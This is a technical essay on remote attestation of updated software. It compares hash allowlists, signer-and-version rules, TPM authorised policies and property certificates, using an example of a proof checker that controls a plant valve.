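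*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Code Transparency Service, which keeps a public, append-only ledger of the code that confidential cloud services run. Before registering an update, the service checks it against a policy, which might require that the build used authorised releases of its libraries. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Google's Project Oak uses for its own software. Oak ties a binary's measurement to a signed endorsement in a transparency log, and the client's verification library checks this.

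The best-known deployed system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple's devices on Apple's servers. Apple records the measurements of its production software in a public log and publishes the software images. A user's device sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running software listed in the log. Apple cannot secretly route one user's requests to a server running altered software, because that software would either be missing from the log or be there for anyone to examine.

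The log proves that Apple published a hash, but a harmful release can go undetected until an outsider examines it. Apple has released the source code of only some components, so researchers must study much of the system as machine code. This is slow, and they can miss a well-hidden flaw. If a maker publishes only hashes and not the binaries, outsiders learn little more than when it issued a release and that everybody received the same one.

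A log also makes it harder to retire old versions. Checker 58 stays in it for good, with a valid proof that it was once approved. A verifier that accepts everything in the log accepts every vulnerable version that the developers ever released. The log therefore needs entries that withdraw earlier ones, or endorsements that expire, and the verifier has to check for withdrawal or expiry each time.

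### Evidence that brings its own checking code

Besides its reference values, a verifier has to keep its code for reading evidence up to date. It needs code for each kind of evidence, since AMD's and Intel's reports have different layouts and certificates. Trustee contains 11 modules for this, and a flaw in one can compromise the results for every platform. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues therefore have the device identify the checking code when it sends its evidence. The verifier fetches this program, hashes it, and runs it in a sandbox that blocks access to the verifier's signing key and limits computing time. The verifier then compares the program's findings with the reference values as usual.

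A corrupted device could supply a checking program that reports whatever the verifier will accept. The sandbox does not prevent this, so the verifier's policy must require an approved hash or signer for the program. The policy must also not rely on how the program identifies itself. Otherwise, a malicious program could label any evidence as a report from Intel hardware, and the verifier would check it against Intel's reference values.

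With TrustMee, the verifier's operator no longer has to maintain the modules, but it does little to help keep the reference values up to date. The inspectorate would still have to add 59 and remove 58, and it would now also have to approve the checking programs, which have the same life cycle as any other software. Listing their exact hashes in a policy keeps an old, vulnerable version from returning, but someone has to amend the policy at every update. The policy needs no amendment if it lists only the signer, but TrustMee then depends on expiry dates and revocation checks to keep the old version out.

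The TrustMee program shortens the list of approved hashes in one case, Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine. A policy file determines which images and commands the untrusted host may request. Most of the file is a fixed template, but the rest varies between deployments, so every deployment's file has a different hash. Trustee passes on only that hash. TrustMee hashes the template separately, checks that hash against a list of approved templates, and reports the permitted images and commands as readable values. For 50 deployments with the same template, the list contains one hash instead of 50.

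The saving comes from reading the variable part of the file instead of hashing it, and the verifier's owner then has to write a rule defining which images and commands are acceptable. It does not depend on sending the program with the evidence, since a new module inside Trustee could split the file in the same way.

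## Can a signature or version number replace the hash?

The inspectorate could have its verifier accept any proof checker that the developers have signed and numbered version 5 or higher, instead of listing hash 58 and later hash 59. If the developers number the repaired checker 5, it and every later release will pass on the day they come out. Updates stop causing false alarms because nobody has to add a hash. However, the developers then decide which releases pass, instead of the inspectorate.

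### The signer and version of an SGX enclave

Intel's SGX supports this rule directly. According to Intel (2016), every enclave has a signed certificate containing the expected hash of its contents, the maker's public key, a product ID and a security version number. The processor hashes the enclave while loading it and refuses to start it if the result doesn't match the certificate. It also checks the signature, then stores a hash of the maker's public key in a register called MRSIGNER. The quote gives the verifier MRSIGNER, the product ID and the version number, as well as MRENCLAVE, the hash of the contents.

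These checks do not establish who the maker is. The processor uses whichever public key the certificate contains, so anyone can alter an enclave, sign it with their own key and run it. The altered enclave will have a different MRSIGNER, but this helps only if the verifier compares MRSIGNER with the value it expects.

Intel (2024) describes a verifier policy that requires an exact match on signer and product ID, and a security version at or above a stated minimum. One sample policy accepts product 123 at security version 5 or higher. Such a policy identifies an enclave "but not a specific build", whereas a policy that lists MRENCLAVE is ordinary hash attestation. Under either policy, the verifier must also reject enclaves in debug mode, because outsiders can read and change their memory.

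Developers are supposed to raise the security version, which is separate from the ordinary release number, only when a release improves security. The developers of checker 59 therefore have to decide whether accepting proofs that divide by zero was a security flaw. It plainly was for a program that guards a valve, but a team that thinks of its checker as a mathematical tool might file the mistake as an ordinary bug. If both checkers have security version 4, no minimum version will accept 59 and reject 58.

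The same number controls access to sealed data, as Anati, Gueron and colleagues explain in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*. An enclave can seal data to its own exact hash, but then no updated version can read it. It can instead seal to its signer, and the processor then derives the encryption key from MRSIGNER and a security version, so nobody has to predict the new version's measurement before the update. An enclave can request keys for its own security version or a lower one. The repaired checker, at version 5, can therefore read what checker 58 sealed at version 4, but checker 58 cannot read what the repaired one seals at version 5.

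The faulty version can still read data it sealed earlier. Anati and colleagues therefore suggest sealing to the exact hash when old data should not be used after a vulnerability is fixed. Their example is a login credential, which the service provider can revoke and replace.

### Signatures in the IMA log

On an ordinary Linux machine, IMA can record a signature beside each file's hash. The maker signs the hash of every file in a package, using a private key that stays off the machine. The package manager stores the signature with the installed file, and IMA copies it into the log when the system opens the file. The verifier replays the log as usual, then checks each signature with the maker's public key instead of looking up the hash, so one key can replace thousands of entries in a list of approved hashes.

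In a demonstration in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, the user signs a copy of the `echo` command and runs it. The verifier raises no alarm, although the policy does not list the file's hash. When the user appends one byte to the file and runs it again, the verifier reports an invalid signature and puts the machine into a failed state.

Signatures only work for files that stay as the maker delivered them. A machine that changes a configuration file cannot sign the new version, because it does not have the private key. openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm* therefore recommends signatures for binaries but not for configuration files. Packaged files can change too. Fedora (2025) changed a tool that attaches signatures to make it verify each one, because some signatures no longer matched their files. Keylime operators have to list the hashes of such files or exclude them, so a short allowlist usually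 remains.

The checker's starting assumptions are easier to handle, because people revise them deliberately. The plant's engineers could sign each revision on a separate computer, and the controller would pass attestation without waiting for the inspectorate. The inspectorate would then rely on the engineers to get the assumptions right.

A more awkward gap is that the signature covers a file's contents but not its name. The IMA documentation gives the example of the command `mv`, which moves files, renamed to `rm`, which deletes them. At the plant, suppose the controller opens the valve whenever the checker reports success. An intruder could replace the checker with a signed copy of `true`, a standard Linux command that does nothing except report success. Every proof would then pass, and so would the signature check. The log records the name, but to notice the swap the verifier needs a list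 of which hashes belong under that name, and signatures were supposed to replace that list.

### Letting a key holder approve new register values

The controller had sealed the valve's key to a TPM register value, so the key was locked when the repaired checker changed the register from 60 to 61. TPM 2.0 has a way around this, and the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)* gives the steps. The controller seals the valve's key to the identity of a public key instead of a register value. The holder of the matching private key then approves the condition "the register holds 60" by signing a hash of it.

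To unseal the data, the controller gives the TPM this approval. The TPM verifies that the approval was signed by the key named at sealing and checks that the value in its own register meets the approved condition. After the repair, the key holder signs a second approval, for 61, and the sealed data does not change.

The key holder can also approve a value late. If an unexpected kernel update changes the register to 64, the key holder can sign an approval for 64 afterwards, so the operator doesn't need a spare copy of the valve's key. Several approvals can be valid at once, so a machine can start with any of several kernels, as Planas (2026) notes in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*, an openSUSE article on encrypted disks.

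The TPM still compares exact register values, so the key holder has to sign an approval for every combination of versions that should work. The usual solution is to have the machine sign these approvals itself. In the openSUSE scheme, the private key can be stored on the encrypted disk, where the update software uses it to approve the values it predicts for a new kernel. This is convenient, but an intruder who takes full control of the running machine could use the key to approve any state.

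### A hash with a minimum version

*PDRIMA* keeps the hash and adds a version check. The design covers devices with ARM TrustZone, a TEE common in embedded equipment. Each entry in its reference list has a component's identifier, expected hash and minimum version. When the device loads a program into the TEE, the program's hash must match exactly and its version must be no lower than the minimum. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, the lookup and both checks added about 8 to 11 milliseconds to loading a program.

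Checking a minimum version number alongside the hash doesn't replace the list of approved hashes or reduce the work of an update. A trusted third party signs the list and builds it into the TEE's kernel image, so approving a new hash still means distributing a new image. The hash check already rejects any version that isn't on the list, so the minimum helps only if someone raises it but leaves an outdated hash on the list.

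### The Trusted Software Repository

File signatures don't cover files that installation scripts rewrite. Ozga and colleagues designed the Trusted Software Repository to sign those files too, by making the scripts predictable. It sits between a Linux distribution's repository and the machines, which use it as another mirror. It checks each package, rewrites the installation scripts, signs every file and rebuilds the package.

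The researchers first counted what package scripts do in Alpine Linux, a small distribution that then had 11,581 packages. Of these, 97.6% had no scripts. Of the other 278, 225 had scripts that would break attestation, and 201 created users or groups. Adding an account puts a known line into one or more of three system files, so only the order of the lines is uncertain.

In their solution, the repository scans all the packages, collects every user and group that any of them might create, and changes each script so that it creates all of them in one fixed order. The three files then have the same contents whichever packages the owner installs, and in whatever order, so the repository can sign them in advance. The drawback is that every machine gets accounts for software it doesn't have. While scanning, the researchers also found two packages that created a user with an empty password and a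 working login shell, which they reported to Alpine.

The repository supported all but 28 packages, or 99.76% of the total. The webmail program roundcubemail, for example, writes a random session key into its configuration, and signing one fixed key for everybody would defeat the purpose of making it random. The researchers deliberately left out alternative command shells because they thought an update should not install one.

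The software runs in an SGX enclave to protect the signing key from whoever runs the repository. The enclave generates the key and never reveals it, even to the machine's administrator. To avoid relying on a mirror that withholds updates, the repository requests the signed package index from 2f + 1 mirrors and accepts a version only when f + 1 of them agree on it. With nine mirrors, f is 4, so five must agree.

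| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to process a package in the enclave, compared with outside it | 1.18 times |
| The same for packages too large for the enclave's memory | 1.96 times |
| Time to process the whole repository | 13.6 minutes instead of 9.5 |
| Size of the repository | 3.6% larger |
| Agreement among nine mirrors on several continents | up to 2.2 seconds |
| Average time to install an update | 141 milliseconds instead of 110 |

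These overheads are small, and most of them fall on the repository rather than on the machines. But the prototype handled only Alpine's package format, and the researchers assumed that the distribution's developers and build systems were trustworthy, so the enclave would also have signed any malicious program that Alpine had signed.

When Ozga and colleagues wrote, proposals to put file signatures into distributions' own packages had not won enough support. Red Hat has since adopted the idea, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 packages contain file signatures. Keylime can recognise the approved signing key from the log, so the policy needs little more than a boot measurement and a hash of the loaded keys. Red Hat also supplies a ready-made measurement policy for Keylime, according to its *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement*. Red Hat's instructions for protecting files locally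 include no equivalent to the rewriting of scripts. For files that change, Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* tells the administrator to switch IMA into a mode that records each file's current hash as correct, even if an intruder has already altered the file.

### A stolen key

In any of the signature schemes, a pass means that the holder of a certain key approved the code. Someone who steals the developers' private key can therefore sign a checker that accepts everything, and it will still pass. Requiring a minimum version doesn't prevent this, because the thief chooses the version number. Intel warns that the thief could also write an enclave that reads data sealed by the genuine enclave on the same machine. Ozga and colleagues mention past leaks of major Linux distributions' signing keys.

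An allowlist would stop the thief only if somebody reviews new hashes before approving them. If the inspectorate automatically imports any manifest with the developers' signature, a thief who has the manifest key can still get malicious software approved by also signing a manifest that lists its hash.

Recovery is harder with signatures. The inspectorate has to stop trusting the old key, and every controller running a genuine checker signed with that key then fails attestation. The developers can re-sign the same checker with a new key, but this changes MRSIGNER, so the checker can no longer read the data it sealed under the old MRSIGNER value. To keep the plants running until the replacement is ready, the inspectorate can accept checker 59 by its exact hash, because the quote still contains MRENCLAVE.

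### A careless release

A bad program can pass even if no one has stolen the signing key. Suppose the developers build checker 70 for a speed test, with a setting that skips the slowest steps of each proof, and release it by mistake under version 5. All 200 controllers could install it and pass on the same day. With an allowlist, the inspectorate could have tried the checker on a false proof first. Intel advises developers to sign test and release versions with separate keys. That would help if the developers picked the wrong file by mistake, but not if they left the setting on in the release build.

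Withdrawing checker 70 is also awkward because it has the same signer, product and version as checker 59, so a minimum version number can't exclude one and allow the other. The developers have to issue a repaired checker as version 6 before the inspectorate can raise the minimum to 6. Until version 6 is released, the inspectorate has to block checker 70 by its hash. A verifier that normally relies on signatures therefore still needs a way to reject individual hashes.

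### A deliberate downgrade

An intruder who cannot get a new program signed may reinstall an old signed version. Checker 58 has a genuine signature, and its flaw becomes public when the developers announce the fix. Whether Checker 58 passes attestation depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What has to match | Does checker 58 pass after the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| SGX signer and version | Signer, product ID and minimum version | Yes, until the inspectorate raises the minimum to 5 |
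| IMA file signature | Signing key | Yes, unless the verifier also checks hashes |
| TPM authorised policy | Register values that the key holder approved | The key still unseals, because the approval for 60 remains valid |
| *PDRIMA* | Exact hash, and a minimum version | No, once the device runs an image with the new list |

According to Keylime, file signatures show that a file came from a trusted source, but they do not prevent someone from replacing the file and its signature with an older version of both.

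Planas describes the equivalent attack on a disk whose key is sealed under an authorised policy. The boot partition is not encrypted, so an attacker can copy the kernel, the other startup files and the signed approval, and wait until somebody publishes a vulnerability in that kernel. The attacker then copies everything back, and the TPM releases the disk's key to the vulnerable system. Changing the signing key and enrolling the machine again would stop this, but doing so after every security update would be a burden. openSUSE now prefers to store the current policy in the TPM's own memory, protected by a recovery PIN, so that a new policy replaces the old one. This needs a TPM feature that dates from 2016, which some devices lack. Planas announced in March 2026 that the next version of openSUSE's tool would drop the older method.

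With SGX, the inspectorate changes one number instead of removing hashes, but deciding when to change it is as hard as deciding when to retire a hash. Intel's sample policies handle a similar problem with the processor's firmware. One accepts firmware up to 120 days out of date, while another accepts outdated firmware unless a particular security advisory applies to it. The inspectorate could likewise allow a long overlap for routine releases and a short one for releases that fix a flaw such as the division by zero.

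### A maker's signature and a certificate

When the developers sign checker 59, they identify it as their product and give it a version number. A property certificate could use the same signature scheme, but it would state that the program with measurement 59 accepts only valid proofs. That statement can be false even if the signature is genuine and the key is safe, so the signer needs evidence for it, such as a review of the source code.

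The security version number comes closest to describing a property of the software, since Intel tells developers to give the same number to equally secure versions. But the number only ranks one maker's releases. Version 5 is supposed to be more secure than version 4, but both could be unfit to control a valve. Anati and colleagues leave it to the maker to tell customers which releases are equally secure.

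If a second company writes its own sound proof checker, a verifier that trusts only the first company's key will reject it. The same verifier will accept checker 70, which the first company signed but which skips steps. To accept the sound checker and reject checker 70, the verifier needs a statement about what each program does.

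## What is a property, and who says that a program has it?

In 2004, *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, and *Property Attestation*, by Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM in Zurich, proposed attesting what the software does instead of which file it is or who made it. Suppose the second company's sound proof checker has measurement 83. Under either proposal, it could pass while checker 70, which skips steps, failed.

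The two groups also had complaints unrelated to updates. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that a film or music company, unable to examine every configuration, would accept a few mainstream ones and reject Linux. A software maker could also seal its customers' documents so that a rival's program could never open them. And a hash log shows the other party exactly which software the machine has loaded, which helps anyone who wants to attack it.

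### What the device should be able to show

Sadeghi and Stüble informally define a property as an aspect of how a platform behaves, judged against a requirement such as a security rule. Their examples include strict separation between processes and built-in measures that conform to privacy law. They set eight requirements for an ideal scheme. At the plant, these would mean the following.

| Requirement | At the plant |
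|---|---|
| Security | A controller cannot claim the property unless someone has certified its configuration |
| Accountability | Others can detect misbehaviour by the certifier |
| Revocability | The certifier can exclude a TPM design that attackers have broken |
| Non-discrimination | The inspectorate can neither favour one company's checker nor learn which one is running |
| Unlinkability | The inspectorate cannot tell that two attestations came from the same controller |
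| Availability | The valve's key stays usable after an update that preserves the property |
| Privacy | The operator decides which properties the controller attests |
| Reduced complexity | The trusted hardware needs few additions |

Sadeghi and Stüble had home computers in mind, and some of these requirements are poorly suited to a chemical plant. The inspectorate has to know which controller it is checking, so it would not want unlinkability. Availability and non-discrimination matter more here, because they would let the plant update its checker or change its supplier without a stoppage.

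### A property as a set

A configuration here means everything that affects the machine's behaviour, including libraries and data files. Each possible configuration either has a given property or lacks it, so we can treat the property as the set P of configurations that have it. A correct allowlist A is a finite subset of P.

An allowlist can wrongly include a configuration outside P, which lets a bad program pass, or omit one inside P, which causes a false alarm. The four checkers compare as follows for the property "accepts only valid proofs", assuming the inspectorate reviews each hash before listing it and its signature rule requires version 5.

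| Checker | In P? | On the hash list? | Passes the signature rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | No | Yes, until someone removes it | No |
| 59 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | No | No, if the review finds the fault | Yes |
| 83 | Yes | No | No |

No allowlist can cover all of P, because a programmer can keep padding checker 59 with instructions that never run. Each addition gives the program a new hash but leaves its behaviour unchanged.

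The set must also consist of complete configurations. If the measurement omits the file of starting assumptions, two controllers can produce identical measurements even though one of them accepts a false theorem, so nobody can truthfully say that the measurement has the property.

### Rice's theorem

Sadeghi and Stüble describe an ideal chip that works out a configuration's properties by itself, but they call this "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. No such chip can handle every program, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input, not on how its code is written. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do.

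No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it accepts only valid proofs, which is the property that matters to the valve. If such a procedure existed, we could wrap any program Q in a new program that ignores the proof it receives, runs Q, and accepts if Q finishes. If Q runs forever, the new program never accepts anything, so it never accepts an invalid proof. If Q finishes, the new program accepts every proof, including invalid ones. The procedure's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

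The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A controller with one megabyte has a finite number of memory states, but 2^8,388,608 is too many to search.

The theorem still allows proofs about a particular program. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues proved in *DICE* that their implementation of a measured-boot protocol is functionally correct, memory-safe, and resistant to attacks that exploit timing or the processor's cache. They also built the implementation into the firmware of a small microcontroller.

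A general check is also possible if it is allowed to reject some good programs. Such a check is sound if every program it passes has the property, and incomplete if it fails some programs that have it. For example, a check might pass a proof checker only if every route to the answer "accept" goes through a particular proof kernel that someone has already proved correct. It would fail checker 83, which has its own kernel. It might also fail a program because of a suspicious instruction that can never run. These errors are safe because they keep the valve shut, although that may disrupt the plant's work. Unlike an allowlist, a sound check can pass infinitely many members of P, including programs that nobody has written yet.

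### Three properties under test

Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether an operating system "isolates processes". The system may stop one program from reading another's memory and still let it learn something from how long operations take. Sadeghi and Stüble note that the property also depends on the policy that the machine enforces locally, even where the enforcement mechanisms are highly trustworthy. A certifier would have to state which leaks count and include the policy in the configuration.

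Poritz and colleagues list the absence of certain vulnerabilities among their examples of security properties. A computer can easily decide the broader claim "has no known vulnerability" by looking the program up in a public database. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the claim concerns what people know and not how the program behaves. But the set of programs that satisfy it changes from day to day. Checker 58 belonged to that set until someone discovered the division by zero, although the program itself hadn't changed. A new program that nobody has examined also has no known vulnerability, even if an intruder wrote it.

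Once the rules of the logic are fixed, whether a program accepts only valid proofs does not change with time. Checker 58 never had this property, whatever its certifier believed. The property is also precise enough to prove. However, a program that rejects every proof has it too. Such a program would keep the pipes safe, but the plant would never run. The inspectorate can accept this, but the operator will also want a statement that the checker accepts the valid proofs the plant needs.

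### Control, analysis and delegation

Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (2006), distinguish three ways to establish that a machine has a property.

With code control, a trusted component makes the program behave as required, for instance by comparing its inputs and outputs with those that the property allows. One example is SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that controls access. The device attests SELinux and the access rules it enforces.

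With code analysis, a trusted component examines the program or checks a proof its maker supplied with it. Haldar and colleagues' semantic attestation is an example.

With delegation, somebody else has already examined the program and signed the conclusion, and the device shows that the signed statement applies to it. Most of the 2004 proposals work this way. The device translates between a property and the configurations certified to have it, without examining what its program does. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2005) distinguished the scheme from Haldar and colleagues' in this way.

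### The property certificate

The certifier signs a pair consisting of a configuration S and a property P, using its private key sk:

certificate = Sign(sk, (S, P))

When the controller runs the repaired checker, its register ends at 61, so the certificate has to pair 61 with "accepts only valid proofs". In the simplest of Sadeghi and Stüble's designs, a modified TPM checks the certificate. It receives the certificate, the property that the inspectorate demands, the public key of a certifier that the inspectorate trusts, and a nonce. It verifies the certifier's signature, checks that the certified property is the demanded one, and checks that the certified configuration matches its own register. If all three checks succeed, the TPM signs the property and the nonce for the inspectorate, which never sees the number 61.

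Checker 83 would bring the register to 85, and a second certificate could pair 85 with the same property. The inspectorate would then accept both companies' checkers without knowing either company's key. Checker 70 would fail unless the certifier had overlooked the skipped steps.

Poritz and colleagues mention manufacturers, evaluation authorities, and companies that certify the code on their own machines as organisations that could issue such certificates. Each verifier's trust policy specifies whose statements it accepts, and about what. A verifier may trust a distributor to identify which binary belongs to which product, but not to vouch for that product's security.

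Everyone also has to mean the same thing by a property's name. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that the interested parties agree on property profiles, modelled on the protection profiles of Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation. Consumers might define one profile for privacy and film companies another for copy protection. Poritz and colleagues give the Common Criteria evaluation of SuSE's enterprise Linux as an example of a ready-made property.

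Certificates can bring back the problem of a growing list. If each certificate covers a whole machine, six components with four versions each could require up to 4,096 certificates. Poritz and colleagues also allow certificates for single components, which would reduce the number to 24, but someone then has to derive the machine's properties from those of its parts. This is harder than looking up 24 hashes, because an untested combination of certified parts can still misread a proof.

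### Who translates

A translator has to match the hash with the certificate and report the property. The choice of translator determines whom the inspectorate and the operator must trust.

| Where the translator runs | What the inspectorate must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the TPM | The TPM, which it trusts already | The chip becomes more complex and expensive |
| In a service on the device | The service and the operating system under it | An intruder who controls the system controls the answers |
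| On a separate machine | That machine, called a verification proxy | Someone has to run it, and it sees the full configuration |
| In a sealed-off compartment of the device | The proxy and the small kernel that isolates it | Few ordinary machines have such a kernel |

The service on the device works with an existing TPM, but Sadeghi and Stüble consider ordinary operating systems unfit to host it. They argue that it makes no sense for a service running on Linux to attest anything more trustworthy than Linux. They assume a very small security kernel that protects the service from all other software.

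Poritz and colleagues proposed the proxy. The inspectorate sends it a nonce, the identity of the controller's attestation key, and its trust policy. The proxy asks the controller for a quote, and the controller sends the quote and the log over a confidential channel. The proxy uses signed directories of software to work out which components the controller has loaded. It then derives their properties from certificates that the trust policy allows, and returns a signed list of the properties. The inspectorate compares this list with its requirements, which it never has to disclose. The proxy should not attest any property unless the measurements extend up to the applications.

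Even with this arrangement, a positive answer reveals whose checker is running if the inspectorate's policy trusts only one company to certify checkers and that company certifies only its own.

The inspectorate also needs a reason to trust the proxy. Poritz and colleagues have the proxy prove its integrity by ordinary hash attestation, since they expect it to have only a few standard configurations. The property scheme therefore still depends on a list of hashes, but the list covers one specialised program instead of everything the plant might run. Updating the proxy causes the same trouble that updating the checker did before, though presumably less often.

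### Moving a sealed key to new software

A certificate can also solve the problem of the valve's key, which the controller had sealed to the register value 60. Under Sadeghi and Stüble's rule, a trusted service on the device may bind the key to a new configuration only if somebody presents a certificate that the new configuration provides the same properties as the old one. The service then reseals the key to 61 before the update, so the controller can use it afterwards. With TPM 2.0's authorised policies, the key holder can approve the value 61 without certifying that the properties are the same.

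The rule needs careful reading when an update repairs a flaw. An honest certifier who knows about the division by zero cannot state that 61 has the same properties as 60, because 60 lacks the required one. The certifier must instead state in the certificate that 61 has the property demanded when the controller sealed the key. Kühn, Kursawe and colleagues take a similar view of patches in *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing*. They say a patch should close a weakness that was never part of the system's specification, so the specified policy stays the same.

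Their design implements the rule as a program called the update manager. The program needs the new register values in advance, so it must have the new binary. It must be able to find all the sealed data, unless the machine seals a single key and encrypts everything else with that key. It can move only data sealed to the current configuration, and it must survive a power failure halfway through. The certifier's identity can be part of the trusted software, so that anyone who seals data to that configuration also accepts the certifier.

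*A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) describes a design that uses an enhanced boot loader and is meant to fit existing computer systems. An ordinary boot loader extends the register with the kernel's hash. A property-based boot loader can look for a certificate that pairs the hash with a property, and extend the register with a value that represents the property.

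Suppose a certifier has found that kernels 07 and 08 both isolate processes, and the number 20 represents this property. The boot loader's own measurement brings the toy register to 41. Joining 41 and 20 gives 4120, which leaves a remainder of 46, so the register holds 46 whichever kernel the controller loads. With ordinary hashes, it would hold 33 for one kernel and 34 for the other. Data sealed to 46 stays readable after the update without resealing.

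An intruder can exploit the same convenience. If researchers later find a flaw in kernel 07, the intruder can reinstall it with its old certificate, bring the register back to 46 and read the data. Korthaus and colleagues call this the version rollback problem. Their solution does not require the machine to contact a trusted third party, and it works even if the TPM's owner is untrustworthy. The second point matters at the plant because the operator owns the TPM and might prefer an old kernel because the new one is slower.

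They also apply the architecture to secure boot on mobile phones, so that the phone's user can rely on any system that loads being in a trustworthy state. A remote verifier's approval would be of little use to the user.

### The verifier as a translator

The verifier in the current IETF architecture does much the same job as the 2004 proxy. It takes in hashes, consults other people's signed statements, and gives the relying party a short result. Two drafts define what that result looks like.

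*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines eight claims. They cover the device's identity, hardware, configuration, executables and file system, the protection of its memory and stored secrets, and the sources of its data. The verifier gives each claim a number in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated, or none. For the executables claim, a verifier could report on the controller as follows.

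| What the verifier finds | Value | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software has loaded | 2 | Affirming |
| All the software is genuine, but some has known flaws, such as checker 58 | 32 | Warning |
| Some of the software is unfamiliar | 33 | Warning |
| Some of the software is on a list of forbidden programs | 96 | Contraindicated |
| The evidence contains parts that the verifier cannot evaluate | 1 | None |

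An unfamiliar program produces only a warning, so the inspectorate still has to decide whether a warning shuts the valve.

*EAT Attestation Results*, or EAR (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), defines the signed message that carries these claims. The message identifies the verifier, gives the time of issue and contains an overall status, which can be no better than the worst single claim. It can also list the policies the verifier applied and include the original evidence, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. This helps with the accountability that Sadeghi and Stüble wanted, but including the evidence gives up the secrecy they also wanted.

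These claims are closer to a hash list than to the 2004 idea of a property. The value 2 for executables means that the verifier recognised and approved the files, but the claim doesn't include the reasons. The configuration claim has a value for "no known vulnerabilities", which is a property but can become false overnight. None of the eight claims covers "accepts only valid proofs". Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but treat the proof or logic behind a particular claim as outside the draft's scope.

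The inspectorate could still use the format. If the policy listed in the message admits only checkers that a certifier has examined for soundness, anyone who knows the policy can infer from the value 2 that the checker has been examined. EAR also permits extensions, so a group of inspectorates could define their own claim.

Neither draft is a finished standard. AR4SI's ninth version lapsed in February 2026, and the tenth, from May, was due to expire on 19 November. The fourth version of EAR, also from May, was due to expire on 27 November and was waiting for another document that it refers to. Internet drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so a lapse does not necessarily mean that the work has been abandoned. Veraison, an open-source verifier project, already has software for the EAR format.

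### Has the list only moved?

A sceptic can object that property certificates remove no work. Somebody still has to examine checker 59, sign a statement about its hash and withdraw the statement about checker 58, and the certifier now keeps the list that the inspectorate used to keep. In *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative AI models, the verifier likewise depends on a trusted authority for a property's reference values and does not recompute them.

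This is true, but a shared certifier can do the work once for everyone. Suppose that three companies each release 12 versions of a proof checker a year, and that 40 inspectorates want to know which are sound. If every inspectorate examines every release, they perform 1,440 reviews in total. A shared certifier performs 36, and can afford logicians whom no single inspectorate would employ. Each inspectorate's policy then has to specify only one property and one public key, and does not change when a fourth company enters the market.

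If the developers obtain the certificate before the release and distribute it with the binary, the controller that installs its update at 2 a.m. already has proof of approval, and nobody at the inspectorate has to import a hash by morning.

A shared hash list could also provide much of this. If the certifier published a signed manifest of sound checkers and 40 verifiers imported it automatically, they would accept the same programs. The certificate adds an explicit reason for each approval, so different verifiers can require different properties of the same binary. It also lets the translator hide the binary's identity from them.

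Poritz and colleagues concede that hashes can be practical and efficient where configurations are relatively stable, as in a company network whose devices share a few standard set-ups. A plant with one supplier and a few planned updates a year fits that description. The case for certificates is stronger for an inspectorate that oversees many plants with different suppliers.

### When the certifier is wrong

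Inspectorates that share a certifier also share its mistakes. If one inspectorate overlooks the division by zero, only its own plants are at risk, but if the certifier overlooks it, the plants of all 40 inspectorates are at risk at once. The inspectorates could demand certificates from two certifiers. This helps if one certifier is corrupt or careless, but it helps less with a subtle flaw that both are likely to miss.

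The device's owner and the verifier must both trust the certifier fully, yet the certifier may pay little for an error. Chen and colleagues expect certifiers to be liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they failed to detect, which they describe as common practice in safety and security testing. Under those terms, if checker 58 opened the valve because of a false theorem and a pipe burst, the plant would have no claim against an honest certifier. The inspectorates could write a stricter contract, but a certifier facing the cost of an explosion would charge for the risk or refuse the work. A public log of certificates would at least show who vouched for checker 58 and when.

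Withdrawing a certificate is harder than deleting a hash if the translator hides the configuration. The inspectorate sees "accepts only valid proofs" and cannot tell whether that answer relied on a certificate since revoked. Sadeghi and Stüble say that the TPM would need extra functions to make this visible. The easy alternative is to issue short-lived certificates, which they call "simple but unsatisfying".

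A short-lived certificate, like an expiring manifest, limits how long checker 58 can keep passing, but a late renewal stops every healthy controller. If certificates lasted one week, the certifier would have to sign a new one for each sound configuration 52 times a year. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the certifier can go offline once it has published its certificates, an advantage that short lifetimes give up.

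Chen and colleagues use a list of revoked configurations instead. Usually the certifier publishes the list, but the device and the verifier can also agree on one. The device then shows, without the certifier's help, that its configuration is not on the list. An inspectorate that distrusts checker 58 can therefore add it to the list itself, before the certifier has finished investigating. The drawback is that the inspectorate again has to keep a list of configurations, though only of bad ones.

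### Why so few machines use it

Keylime, NVIDIA's service and the other deployed systems described earlier compare hashes or check signatures. There is little direct evidence of why property certificates did not replace them, but the proposals suggest several obstacles.

Sadeghi and Stüble's service and Kühn and colleagues' update manager both assume a small security kernel. Kühn and colleagues warn that their solutions give weaker guarantees on Linux or Windows, and almost all the machines that might have used either design ran one of those systems. The proxy on a separate machine avoids this requirement, but it best suits large organisations with mixed equipment. Organisations with uniform equipment could manage with hashes, as Poritz and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

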